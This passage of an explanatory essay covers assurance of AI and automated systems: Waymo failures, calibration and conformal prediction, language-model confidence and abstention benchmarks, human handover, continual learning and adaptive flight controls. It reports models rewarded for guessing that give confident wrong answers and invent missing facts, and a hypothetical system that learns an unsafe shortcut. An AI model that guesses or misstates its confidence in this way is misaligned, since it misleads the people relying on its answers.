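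The same event can also disrupt the connection between the cars and the people helping them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage affected mobile phone networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. The cars and their remote helpers are not independent safeguards, just as two backup channels that run the same program are not.

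Each car failed by stopping with its hazard lights on. One stopped car is unlikely to hit anybody, but many can block a city in an emergency. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over or return to base. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive confirmed that the reported locations were clear. The service resumed the next day.

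Waymo's main correction was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some of the human checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how often those checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much protection is lost.

The correction also deals with the emergency that has just happened. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could combine dark traffic signals with blocked roads and lost phone connections, so good performance in the next power cut would not prove that the cars can handle one.

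### A familiar bus and an unfamiliar program

The school-bus failures show that a system can stop working properly even when its surroundings stay the same. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too early.

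Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. It caused no known trouble of this kind until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car correctly waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus, and would then drive on.

The new release had caused a distribution shift inside the car, because the older feature now received predictions unlike those it had handled before. Engineers could have tested the new prediction method alone and found it an improvement, but they had to test the two parts together at a stopped school bus to find this fault.

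Unlike the blackout failure, this one was unsafe. The cars had safely stopped or were slowing to a stop, but then they drove on. Waymo reports no collisions and says that the sensors for detecting people kept working throughout. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded one car that stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street.

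Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then announced a formal recall in December. By then police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, but then drove past the extended stop arms because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, says that the car sent the worker, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the worker answered "No". Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus.

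In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many stopped buses the cars have since passed without being cited.

### Water on the road

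Flooding tests whether a car can respond sensibly at the limits of the conditions it is designed to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault that Waymo reported in May 2026. On faster roads, a car that detected a lane possibly too flooded to cross might slow down without stopping, and could then lose control in the water. Better flood detection would not have been enough to fix this, because the car could already detect the danger but did not respond adequately.

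Several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a November storm in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company again suspended its service. Stopping the whole fleet is a reasonable response to conditions outside the operational design domain, but the company needs to do it before the cars get stuck, and a weather forecast can give more warning than a camera.

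Regulators can also limit the conditions in which a system operates. In June, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars might enter freeway construction zones, a fault that led to a recall of 3,871 units, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that state regulators barred the fleet from California's freeways the day before the November pause, after a series of safety incidents. The ban means the cars don't have to handle those roads while Waymo works on the faults, but it doesn't make the software more robust.

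## Can it recognise the limits of its own competence?

To recognise the limits of its competence, a system must estimate how likely its output is to be right, detect inputs unlike those it was built for, decide when to withhold an answer or raise an alarm, and hand the task over early enough for someone else to take it on. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, a car that slows down for a flooded lane but keeps driving has detected a danger without responding properly.

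### Confidence that matches results

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A runway detector that reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 images should be correct on about 950 of them.

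Besides being calibrated, the system needs to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong. A conflict detector that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but a controller can't tell from that number which warnings to double-check.

Engineers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Another measure, the Brier score, looks at each answer separately. If *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of being right, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score over *n* answers is

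(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A mistake made with 95% confidence adds about 0.90 to the sum, while one made with 55% confidence adds about 0.30. A system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates.

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Engineers track coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, which is its error rate on those cases. Suppose an arrival assistant would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and it passes the 200 cases it is least sure of to an air traffic controller. If those 200 include 40 of the 50 mistakes, coverage is 80% and selective risk falls from 5% to 1.25%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 200 cases would include only about 10 mistakes, and selective risk would stay at 5% even though the controller handled a fifth of the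 cases.

### A guarantee for similar cases

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin around each new prediction. Suppose a team has a model that predicts landing times. It takes 999 past arrivals that it did not use for training, called the calibration cases, and gives each a score, here the size of the model's error in seconds. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For *n* calibration cases and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

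*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a tolerated error of 1%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 45 seconds, the system reports every new landing time as its prediction plus or minus 45 seconds.

The method works because the next arrival's error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th in size among all the errors, old and new. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case the true landing time falls inside the margin. This holds for any model, though a poor one will have a wide margin.

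For a classifier, the result is a set of possible labels instead of a margin. It might be "runway" for a clear picture and "runway or road" for an unclear one, and the system could alert the pilot whenever the set contains more than one label. But the 99% guarantee applies to all pictures together, so the single-label answers could be right less than 99% of the time.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If all the calibration arrivals were in calm weather, strong wind could make the errors much larger, and the 45-second margin might cover only 80% of arrivals. The method does not detect this change. Aircraft that arrive on the same afternoon also share the same wind, so 999 arrivals from three days are a worse guide to next month than 999 from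 different days.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 95% of arrivals take place in good weather, where the margin covers 99.9% of them, and 5% in storms, where it covers 82%. Overall coverage is still 99%, but the system does badly when controllers most need it. The team could calibrate separately for storms if it had data from enough storm arrivals.

Guaranteeing very low error rates also takes a great deal of data. For a rate of one in a billion, the team would need at least 999,999,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula requires a score higher than any in the calibration set. Conformal prediction can help a system decide when to request help, but it can't realistically prove failure rates as low as aviation requires for catastrophic failures.

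### Why most alarms can be false

A model's confidence is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary image classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the labels it was trained on. If those labels are only "car", "lorry" and "bicycle", it has no "none of these" option, and it might give a new type of scooter a 97% chance of being a bicycle.

Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. If each input has a clear meaning, such as aircraft speed, the detector can check that its value is within the range permitted by the operational design domain. For images, it can measure how much a network's internal representation of a new picture differs from those of the training pictures. It can also compare the outputs of several networks and treat disagreement as a warning, though networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

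A detector can look excellent in tests and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is outside the operational design domain, and the detector catches 99% of these cases but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million cases:

| | Cases | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the domain | 100 | 99 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

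Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even when the detector is working properly, because ordinary cases are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the unusual ones. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on conditions. On a foggy day when 1 case in 10 is outside the domain, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A system that uses the weather forecast as well as the camera could therefore give more useful warnings. Engineers might also require the alarm to persist over several images. That would remove brief false alarms but not those with a lasting cause, such as a dirty lens, and it would delay real alarms.

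The 99% detection rate is uncertain because testers can measure it only on unusual cases they have collected or imagined, and the next unusual case may differ from these.

### What language models report about themselves

Developers can ask a language model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

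Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as awareness of limits, so doing worse than the random guesser doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.25. Flash-Lite, however, was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions, which is separate evidence of a calibration problem.

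Results also depend heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and 0.48 for the other models. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six leading models on judging the age of a text's author, found that for five of them confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

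Answers given with the highest confidence matter most for safety because they might go unchecked. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in mathematical proofs. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.008, compared with 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Most of the other models were severely overconfident at that level, so a rule that accepted their most confident answers would have accepted many wrong ones.

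The way developers measure confidence matters too. They can use the probability a model assigns to its answer, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared such measures in models that answer questions about images. The probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 comparisons when the models answered without written reasoning, but agreement was best in 13 of 16 when they wrote out their reasoning. A team that switches on reasoning to improve accuracy may therefore make its old confidence threshold unsafe.

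Training can help even a weak model signal when it is likely to be wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, to report its confidence and tested it on 500 questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 28%, but the share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 84.8% to 13.3%. This made the model's confidence a much better guide to which answers to discard.

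### Can a model decline to answer?

A model asked how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram can't work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain abstention, which means not giving a definite answer when none is justified. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing.

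AbstentionBench tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer, which ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well.

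Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy. In one test, the researchers deleted the facts from a word problem, leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the problem.

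The models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it by abstaining. A model can therefore estimate its confidence well and still answer when it should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training encourages models to commit to an answer. An instruction describing when not to answer improved abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals.

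These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on at least one of the datasets. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions about short passages, including some that the passages do not answer. The leading commercial models still wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, even though they only needed to check the passage they were given. Openly available models without extra training wrongly answered 28.9% to 51.1%.

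Unanswerable questions are also only one kind of limit. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that most tests classify the question, but the real issue may be why a particular model can't answer it. For example, a controller may know which height is safe for an aircraft when the model does not. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests for gaps in knowledge by asking about invented concepts, and reports that a model's behaviour on these is a reliable guide to its behaviour on rare real ones. A separate test would be needed to find out whether this carries over to rare traffic situations.

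### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers have been rewarding models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

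They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a 90% target, a mistake costs nine points. Answering with 80% confidence then loses one point on average, while answering with 95% confidence gains half a point.

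OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions to show how much the scoring matters. The last two columns add the scores the models would get if mistakes were penalised.

| Per 100 questions | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 9-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
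| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | 24 | −51 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | 22 | −4 | −212 |

By the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly better than the newer model, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. The newer model is much more cautious but still far from safe, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

This argument explains why a developer who wants a high score would end up with a model that guesses, but it is not experimental evidence that training a new model under different scoring makes it abstain more. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it with two other explanations. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that false answers are still avoidable, because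 a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else.

In a safety-critical job, how confident a system must be before it acts should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In Bieger and Thórisson's toy version of arrival control, landing two aircraft too close together loses 100 times as many points as a landing earns. If passing a case to a controller scores zero, the system should act only when it is more than 99% sure. For real aircraft the threshold would be far higher, and engineers would need a very large number of cases to check that the system's confidence was accurate at that level.

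### Handing over in time

An alert protects people only if somebody can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, from error detection, in which the person has to notice that an output is wrong. Handover demands less of the person, but they must still know enough about the situation to take control safely.

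Handing control to a person takes time. A driver who has been reading may need ten seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. At 65 mph, the car travels about 290 metres in that time. A camera that detects a fog bank from 100 metres gives less than four seconds' warning at that speed, so the car needs to slow down by itself or switch to a backup controller. In air traffic control, the warning must leave time for the controller to choose an instruction, the pilot to respond and the aircraft to turn. Handover tests should continue until the danger has passed, because a driver may have both hands on the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

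A handover can also fail because the person makes the wrong decision. The Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin asked a remote worker for help, but the worker gave the wrong answer, so the car drove past the bus.

Frequent false alarms make such mistakes more likely. Suppose 100 cases are outside the operational design domain, and an attentive person without a detector would catch 90 of them. With the detector from the earlier example, the person looks only when it raises an alarm. Because 99 alarms in 100 are false, the person gets used to dismissing them and wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real ones, about 20. The detector misses one more, so 21 cases go unnoticed instead of 10. These figures are invented, but they show how adding a good detector can make the person and detector together less safe than the person alone.

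People can also rely too much on a system that rarely raises an alarm, because they take silence to mean that all is well. The clinicians who saw a biased model's advice became less accurate than they had been without it, even though they could reject the advice. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Their framework is a synthesis of earlier research, not a new experiment.

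### Learning where a tool fails

Air traffic controllers already work safely with tools that are often wrong. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) draws on observations of controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and on discussions with 12 controllers that averaged an hour. The tools observed included one that predicts when aircraft will come too close together.

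One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful. Controllers also share tips about the tools, and teams differ in how they use them. Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where to rely on a tool more or less. They conclude that AI tools can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can recognise where the tools fail.

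The study supports this conclusion for the tools the controllers were using. Extending it to AI is an inference that depends on whether controllers can learn an AI tool's failures in the same way. A conventional tool might, for example, assume that every aircraft will keep flying straight ahead. It will then give false warnings about aircraft that are about to turn, and a controller who knows the planned routes can soon see why. Controllers can learn this failure because it has a visible cause, happens often and doesn't change over time.

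A learned model may lack all three advantages. If it relies on an incidental cue in its data, two situations that look alike to a controller may get very different results. If it fails once in 100,000 cases, a controller may work with it for years without seeing a failure, so the failures of a more accurate model can be harder to learn. An update can also change where the model fails, so controllers' experience can become out of date without their knowing it.

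Freezing the model solves only the last of these problems. A frozen model will keep failing in the same situations, but people still need a way to find them. For the small collision-avoidance network, engineers can list every table entry it gets wrong. For a model that uses a camera or contains a language model, they can search for failures in a simulator and try to describe them in terms controllers could use, such as "unreliable when two aircraft turn at once". They should then test whether controllers who have learned that description catch more of the model's mistakes in new cases. If they don't, the controllers don't have a usable understanding of where the model fails, and Procter and Rouncefield's findings don't justify accepting an imperfect tool.

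## Should it keep learning while in service?

Bieger and Thórisson want automation to learn throughout its working life, while regulators want to approve a finished product. Each side can show how the other's safety evidence goes out of date, because learning changes a model after it has been tested, and freezing the model keeps its weaknesses the same but doesn't stop traffic, equipment and rules from changing.

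### The case for learning on the job

Controllers' rules can change daily, so engineers who write a separate program for each task would have to keep revising those programs. A frozen model can't correct itself either. Suppose a new procedure adds 40 seconds to every arrival from the north but none from the south. A frozen landing-time model will misjudge the gaps between the two streams until someone retrains it. A model that learned from each landing could remove most of the error within days.

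A frozen model's test results also become less relevant as traffic changes, because they show only how it handled last year's traffic.

Human controllers also learn on the job, and they don't lose their licences for it. Bieger and Thórisson note that people trust controllers because of certification, regular evaluation, retraining and colleagues who notice odd behaviour. None of these requires controllers to stay the same after they are certified. An authority that licenses them therefore needs a reason to refuse a machine because it keeps learning.

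### The case against

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, writes in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that aircraft autopilots don't learn because learning would invalidate their certification. Approval assumes that the system will never change, but a system that learns changes its behaviour.

The runway detector got 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, which supported an upper limit of about 2.2% on its true error rate. That limit applies only to the weights that were tested. If the detector adjusts its weights after a landing, engineers have no test results for the version now flying.

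A system can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, especially where accidents are rare. Suppose a slightly smaller gap between arrivals raises the chance of a dangerous encounter from one in a million to one in 100,000. A system that tries the smaller gap 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of having no dangerous encounter, and it gets the extra landings every time. It will tend to learn that the smaller gap is better unless its designers set a fixed minimum.

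Learning in service is harder to manage across a fleet. If 100 aircraft learn separately, they soon become 100 different systems, and an accident investigator must find out what the crashed aircraft had learned by the time of the crash. If they share what they learn, one aircraft's mistake can spread to the other 99.

The comparison with human controllers is therefore limited, because a controller rarely changes much between checks, while a program could change substantially within hours of passing one. Still, the comparison suggests that assurance might involve frequent checks and limits on how much the program can change between them. Winfield considers the problem hard but not intractable.

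### Where the regulators draw the line

The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI is trained beforehand and stays fixed in service, and each version goes through assurance before use. Learning AI keeps changing in service through its own learning mechanism, so nobody can qualify each version, and the evidence has to cover the learning itself.

Learned AI can still improve, because a manufacturer may record data in service, retrain the model and release a new version, as long as it assures that version too. The FAA points out that data from service can quickly reveal deficiencies, but that assuring each update limits how often updates can be released. It wants methods that scale the amount of assurance work to the size of the revision.

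The agency treats AI that keeps learning in service as a subject for research. It warns that such a system may learn anomalous or inaccurate information and gradually lose its initial safety. New regulations might require active monitoring or recurrent certification, similar to how authorities already treat controllers.

EASA also prefers offline training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Issue 02 of its concept paper separates training from use and concentrates on a static model under strict version control. The draft rules in NPA 2025-07 are more explicit and exclude online learning systems, if 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone pilots, reports them correctly.

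Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, but this does not necessarily mean learning in service, because a developer can train a system by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it. EASA does not list learning in service among the additions it announced in June 2026. mefby describes a provision for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, but this could equally serve a frozen model. In its September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment. This leaves drift for the organisation to manage, and nothing in these accounts suggests that EASA now wants the model to adapt by itself.

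### Why new training damages old skills

Even if regulators allowed it, a neural network that went on learning could lose skills it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores many skills in the same weights, and training on a new task changes those weights with nothing to protect the earlier skills.

Even a model with two weights can lose accuracy on old cases when it trains on new ones. Suppose it predicts an arrival's delay in minutes as *a* + *b* × *e*, where *e* is 1 for landings to the east and 0 for landings to the west. The true delays are 2 minutes to the east and 3 to the west. Both weights start at 0, and the model trains only on eastern landings, which raises the weights equally until each is 1 and the prediction is 2. The wind then changes, and the model trains only on western landings. Because *e* is now 0, only *a* changes,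 rising to 3. The western prediction is now correct, but the eastern one has become 3 + 1 = 4, twice the true delay.

The model could do both tasks correctly with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but fitting the western data didn't require changing *b*.

| Training | *a* | *b* | East (true delay 2) | West (true delay 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then west only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
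| Then west, with replay of east | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Then west, with a penalty on change | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A separate module for west | 1 (east), 3 (west) | 1 (east) | 2 | 3 |

Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. It works well here, but the developer has to keep the old data, and the system can still forget how to handle any situation missing from the store.

The penalty comes from *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017). Training minimises the error on the new task plus

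(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²,

where *w*ᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example both weights matter equally to eastern landings. With λ and both *F* values set to 1, and half the squared error as the measure of error, training stops at *a* = 2 and each prediction is a minute out. The penalty resists changes to each weight separately, so it misses the solution in which one weight rises and the other falls.

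Adding a separate module for each new task protects the old skills completely, because the old weights never change. But the system must select which module to use, and the system grows with every task. A new module also gains nothing from the old ones unless the designer connects them.

Long training can also cause a different problem. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that standard methods gradually lost the ability to learn, until a deep network did no better than a shallow one. Resetting a few little-used neurons at regular intervals prevented this. A system meant to learn for 20 years would need protection against both problems.

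### How far large models have come

Large models give developers more room to separate old knowledge from new. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, used a language model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any input. To teach the model new facts, the researchers updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary retraining of all the weights and 71% after a common method that trains a small added module.

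The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, for the same improvement on a new task, reinforcement learning did less damage to old skills than training on examples of correct answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which tends to keep its behaviour closer to where it started. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) gets a similar benefit from demonstrations. A copy of the model that sees a demonstration acts as the teacher, and the model learns to give the same answers without seeing the demonstration. In the paper's tests, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

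This is real progress, but a good average can hide the loss that matters most for safety. If emergency descents make up one in 1,000 test cases, and a model completely forgets how to handle them, its average score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Developers need to test each rare and dangerous situation separately after every update, and a system that updates itself all day leaves no time for that.

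### What happened when flight controls adapted

Aviation has tried systems that adjust themselves in flight. They changed far less than a learning network might, usually only the controller's gain, which is how strongly it responds to an error. A small tail movement that has little effect in thin air can jolt an aircraft in dense air, so the gain has to fall as the aircraft descends. Designers usually calculate the right gain for each speed and height in advance and store the values in a table.

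The MH-96 controller on the third X-15, an American rocket plane, set its own gain. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly and steadily, a sign that they were close to instability, and then held it there. It could change only the gains for pitch, roll and yaw, within set limits.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the aircraft's controls during a climb to 266,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument, and the aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 had begun to oscillate strongly, and the oscillation kept it from lowering the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke up, killing Adams.

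Investigators attributed the loss of control to the pilot's distraction, misreading of the display and possibly vertigo, but the adaptive controller then removed the chance of recovery. The aircraft's 64 earlier flights offered little evidence about a dive out of a hypersonic spin.

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof that its adjustments would keep the aircraft stable. Later researchers developed such proofs, and a simple case shows how they work. Let *x* be an aircraft's deviation from its intended path, which changes at the rate (*a* − *k*)*x*. The number *a* is unknown and describes how strongly the deviation tends to grow, and *k* is the controller's gain. The controller raises *k* at the rate γ*x*², where γ sets how fast it adapts. Define

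*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *a* − 1)²/(2γ).

Then *V* changes at the rate

(*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *a* − 1)*x*² = −*x*².

*V* therefore never rises. If it starts at *V*₀, the deviation never exceeds √(2*V*₀), whatever values *k* takes. This bound provides assurance of the learning itself, which the FAA says learning AI will need.

The proof assumes that *a* is fixed and that the controls can move as far and as fast as the controller commands, but real controls have limits. With this rule *k* also never falls, so constant sensor noise would slowly drive it up until a real aircraft began to shake. Engineers add further rules to prevent that, and each one needs its own analysis.

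In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that kept learning in flight. A conventional controller provided most of the control, and the network added corrections when the aircraft did not respond as expected. The team limited the flight conditions and the network's commands, and a monitor could switch off the experimental system and return the aircraft to its ordinary controls.

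When the team simulated a jammed tail surface, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch with the network on (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007). But pilots also tended to set off a rolling oscillation, in which their corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. The pilot and the network were both adapting, and such an interaction is hard to find by testing the network alone. NASA later flew much simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, partly because a controller with fewer changing numbers is easier to analyse.

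A jammed tail is the strongest argument for learning in service, because the pilot has only seconds and engineers can't retrain the system in time. But such cases are unusual. A controller can enter a new separation minimum as a setting, and when traffic changes over months, engineers have time to test an update. Continuous learning is worth its risks mainly when conditions change in ways nobody could have prepared for, and too quickly for anyone to check a new version.

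### Approving changes before they happen

For slower changes, a regulator can approve a plan for future updates along with the original product. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, calls this a predetermined change control plan. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on using them for AI. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Updates can't change the device's intended use. An update that follows the plan needs no new application, and the guidance allows both automatic and manual updates.

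Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act does something similar. A substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment. If the system continues to learn in service, however, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 108 does not extend this exemption to aviation, because it carries over only the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EASA could still adopt the idea.

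A hypothetical device checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners but not for children or other diseases. On every type of scanner, a new version must find at least 93% of collapsed lungs and do no more than 2 percentage points worse than the originally approved version.

1. A hospital buys a new scanner, and monitoring shows that the device finds only 88% of collapsed lungs on its images.
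2. The manufacturer collects and labels images from several hospitals with that scanner, and sets some aside for testing.
3. It retrains the model, which now finds 94% on the new scanner but only 91% on an older one, down from 95%. The model has partly forgotten the old scanner, so the update fails.
4. The manufacturer adds stored images from the older scanner and trains again. The model now finds 94% on the new scanner and 95% on the old one.
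5. The new version runs silently beside the old one for a month, then goes to a few hospitals, and finally to all of them. The manufacturer keeps the old version ready in case it has to go back.

If the manufacturer later wants to use the device on children, the plan does not apply and it must return to the FDA.

The details of such a plan determine how much protection it gives. With 400 collapsed lungs in a test set, a measured detection rate of 95% has a margin of about 2 points either way, so the test could miss a real decline of 1 point. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the manufacturer tries ten on separate test sets, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or demand a stricter result after each failure. Comparing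 each version with the originally approved one also matters, because if each only had to come within 2 points of the one before, five updates could lower performance by 10 points.

Staged release limits how many people a bad update can harm, but rare faults then take longer to appear. If a fault occurs on average once in every 10,000 days of driving by a single car, it would appear about every three days in a fleet of 3,000 cars but take almost a year to appear in a trial with 30. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an ordinary software release, not from cars that learned on the road, so retraining offline does not by itself make a change safe. Testers need to include the situations that an update might affect, such as stopped school buses, rather than wait for them to occur.

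### When the weights stay frozen but the behaviour changes

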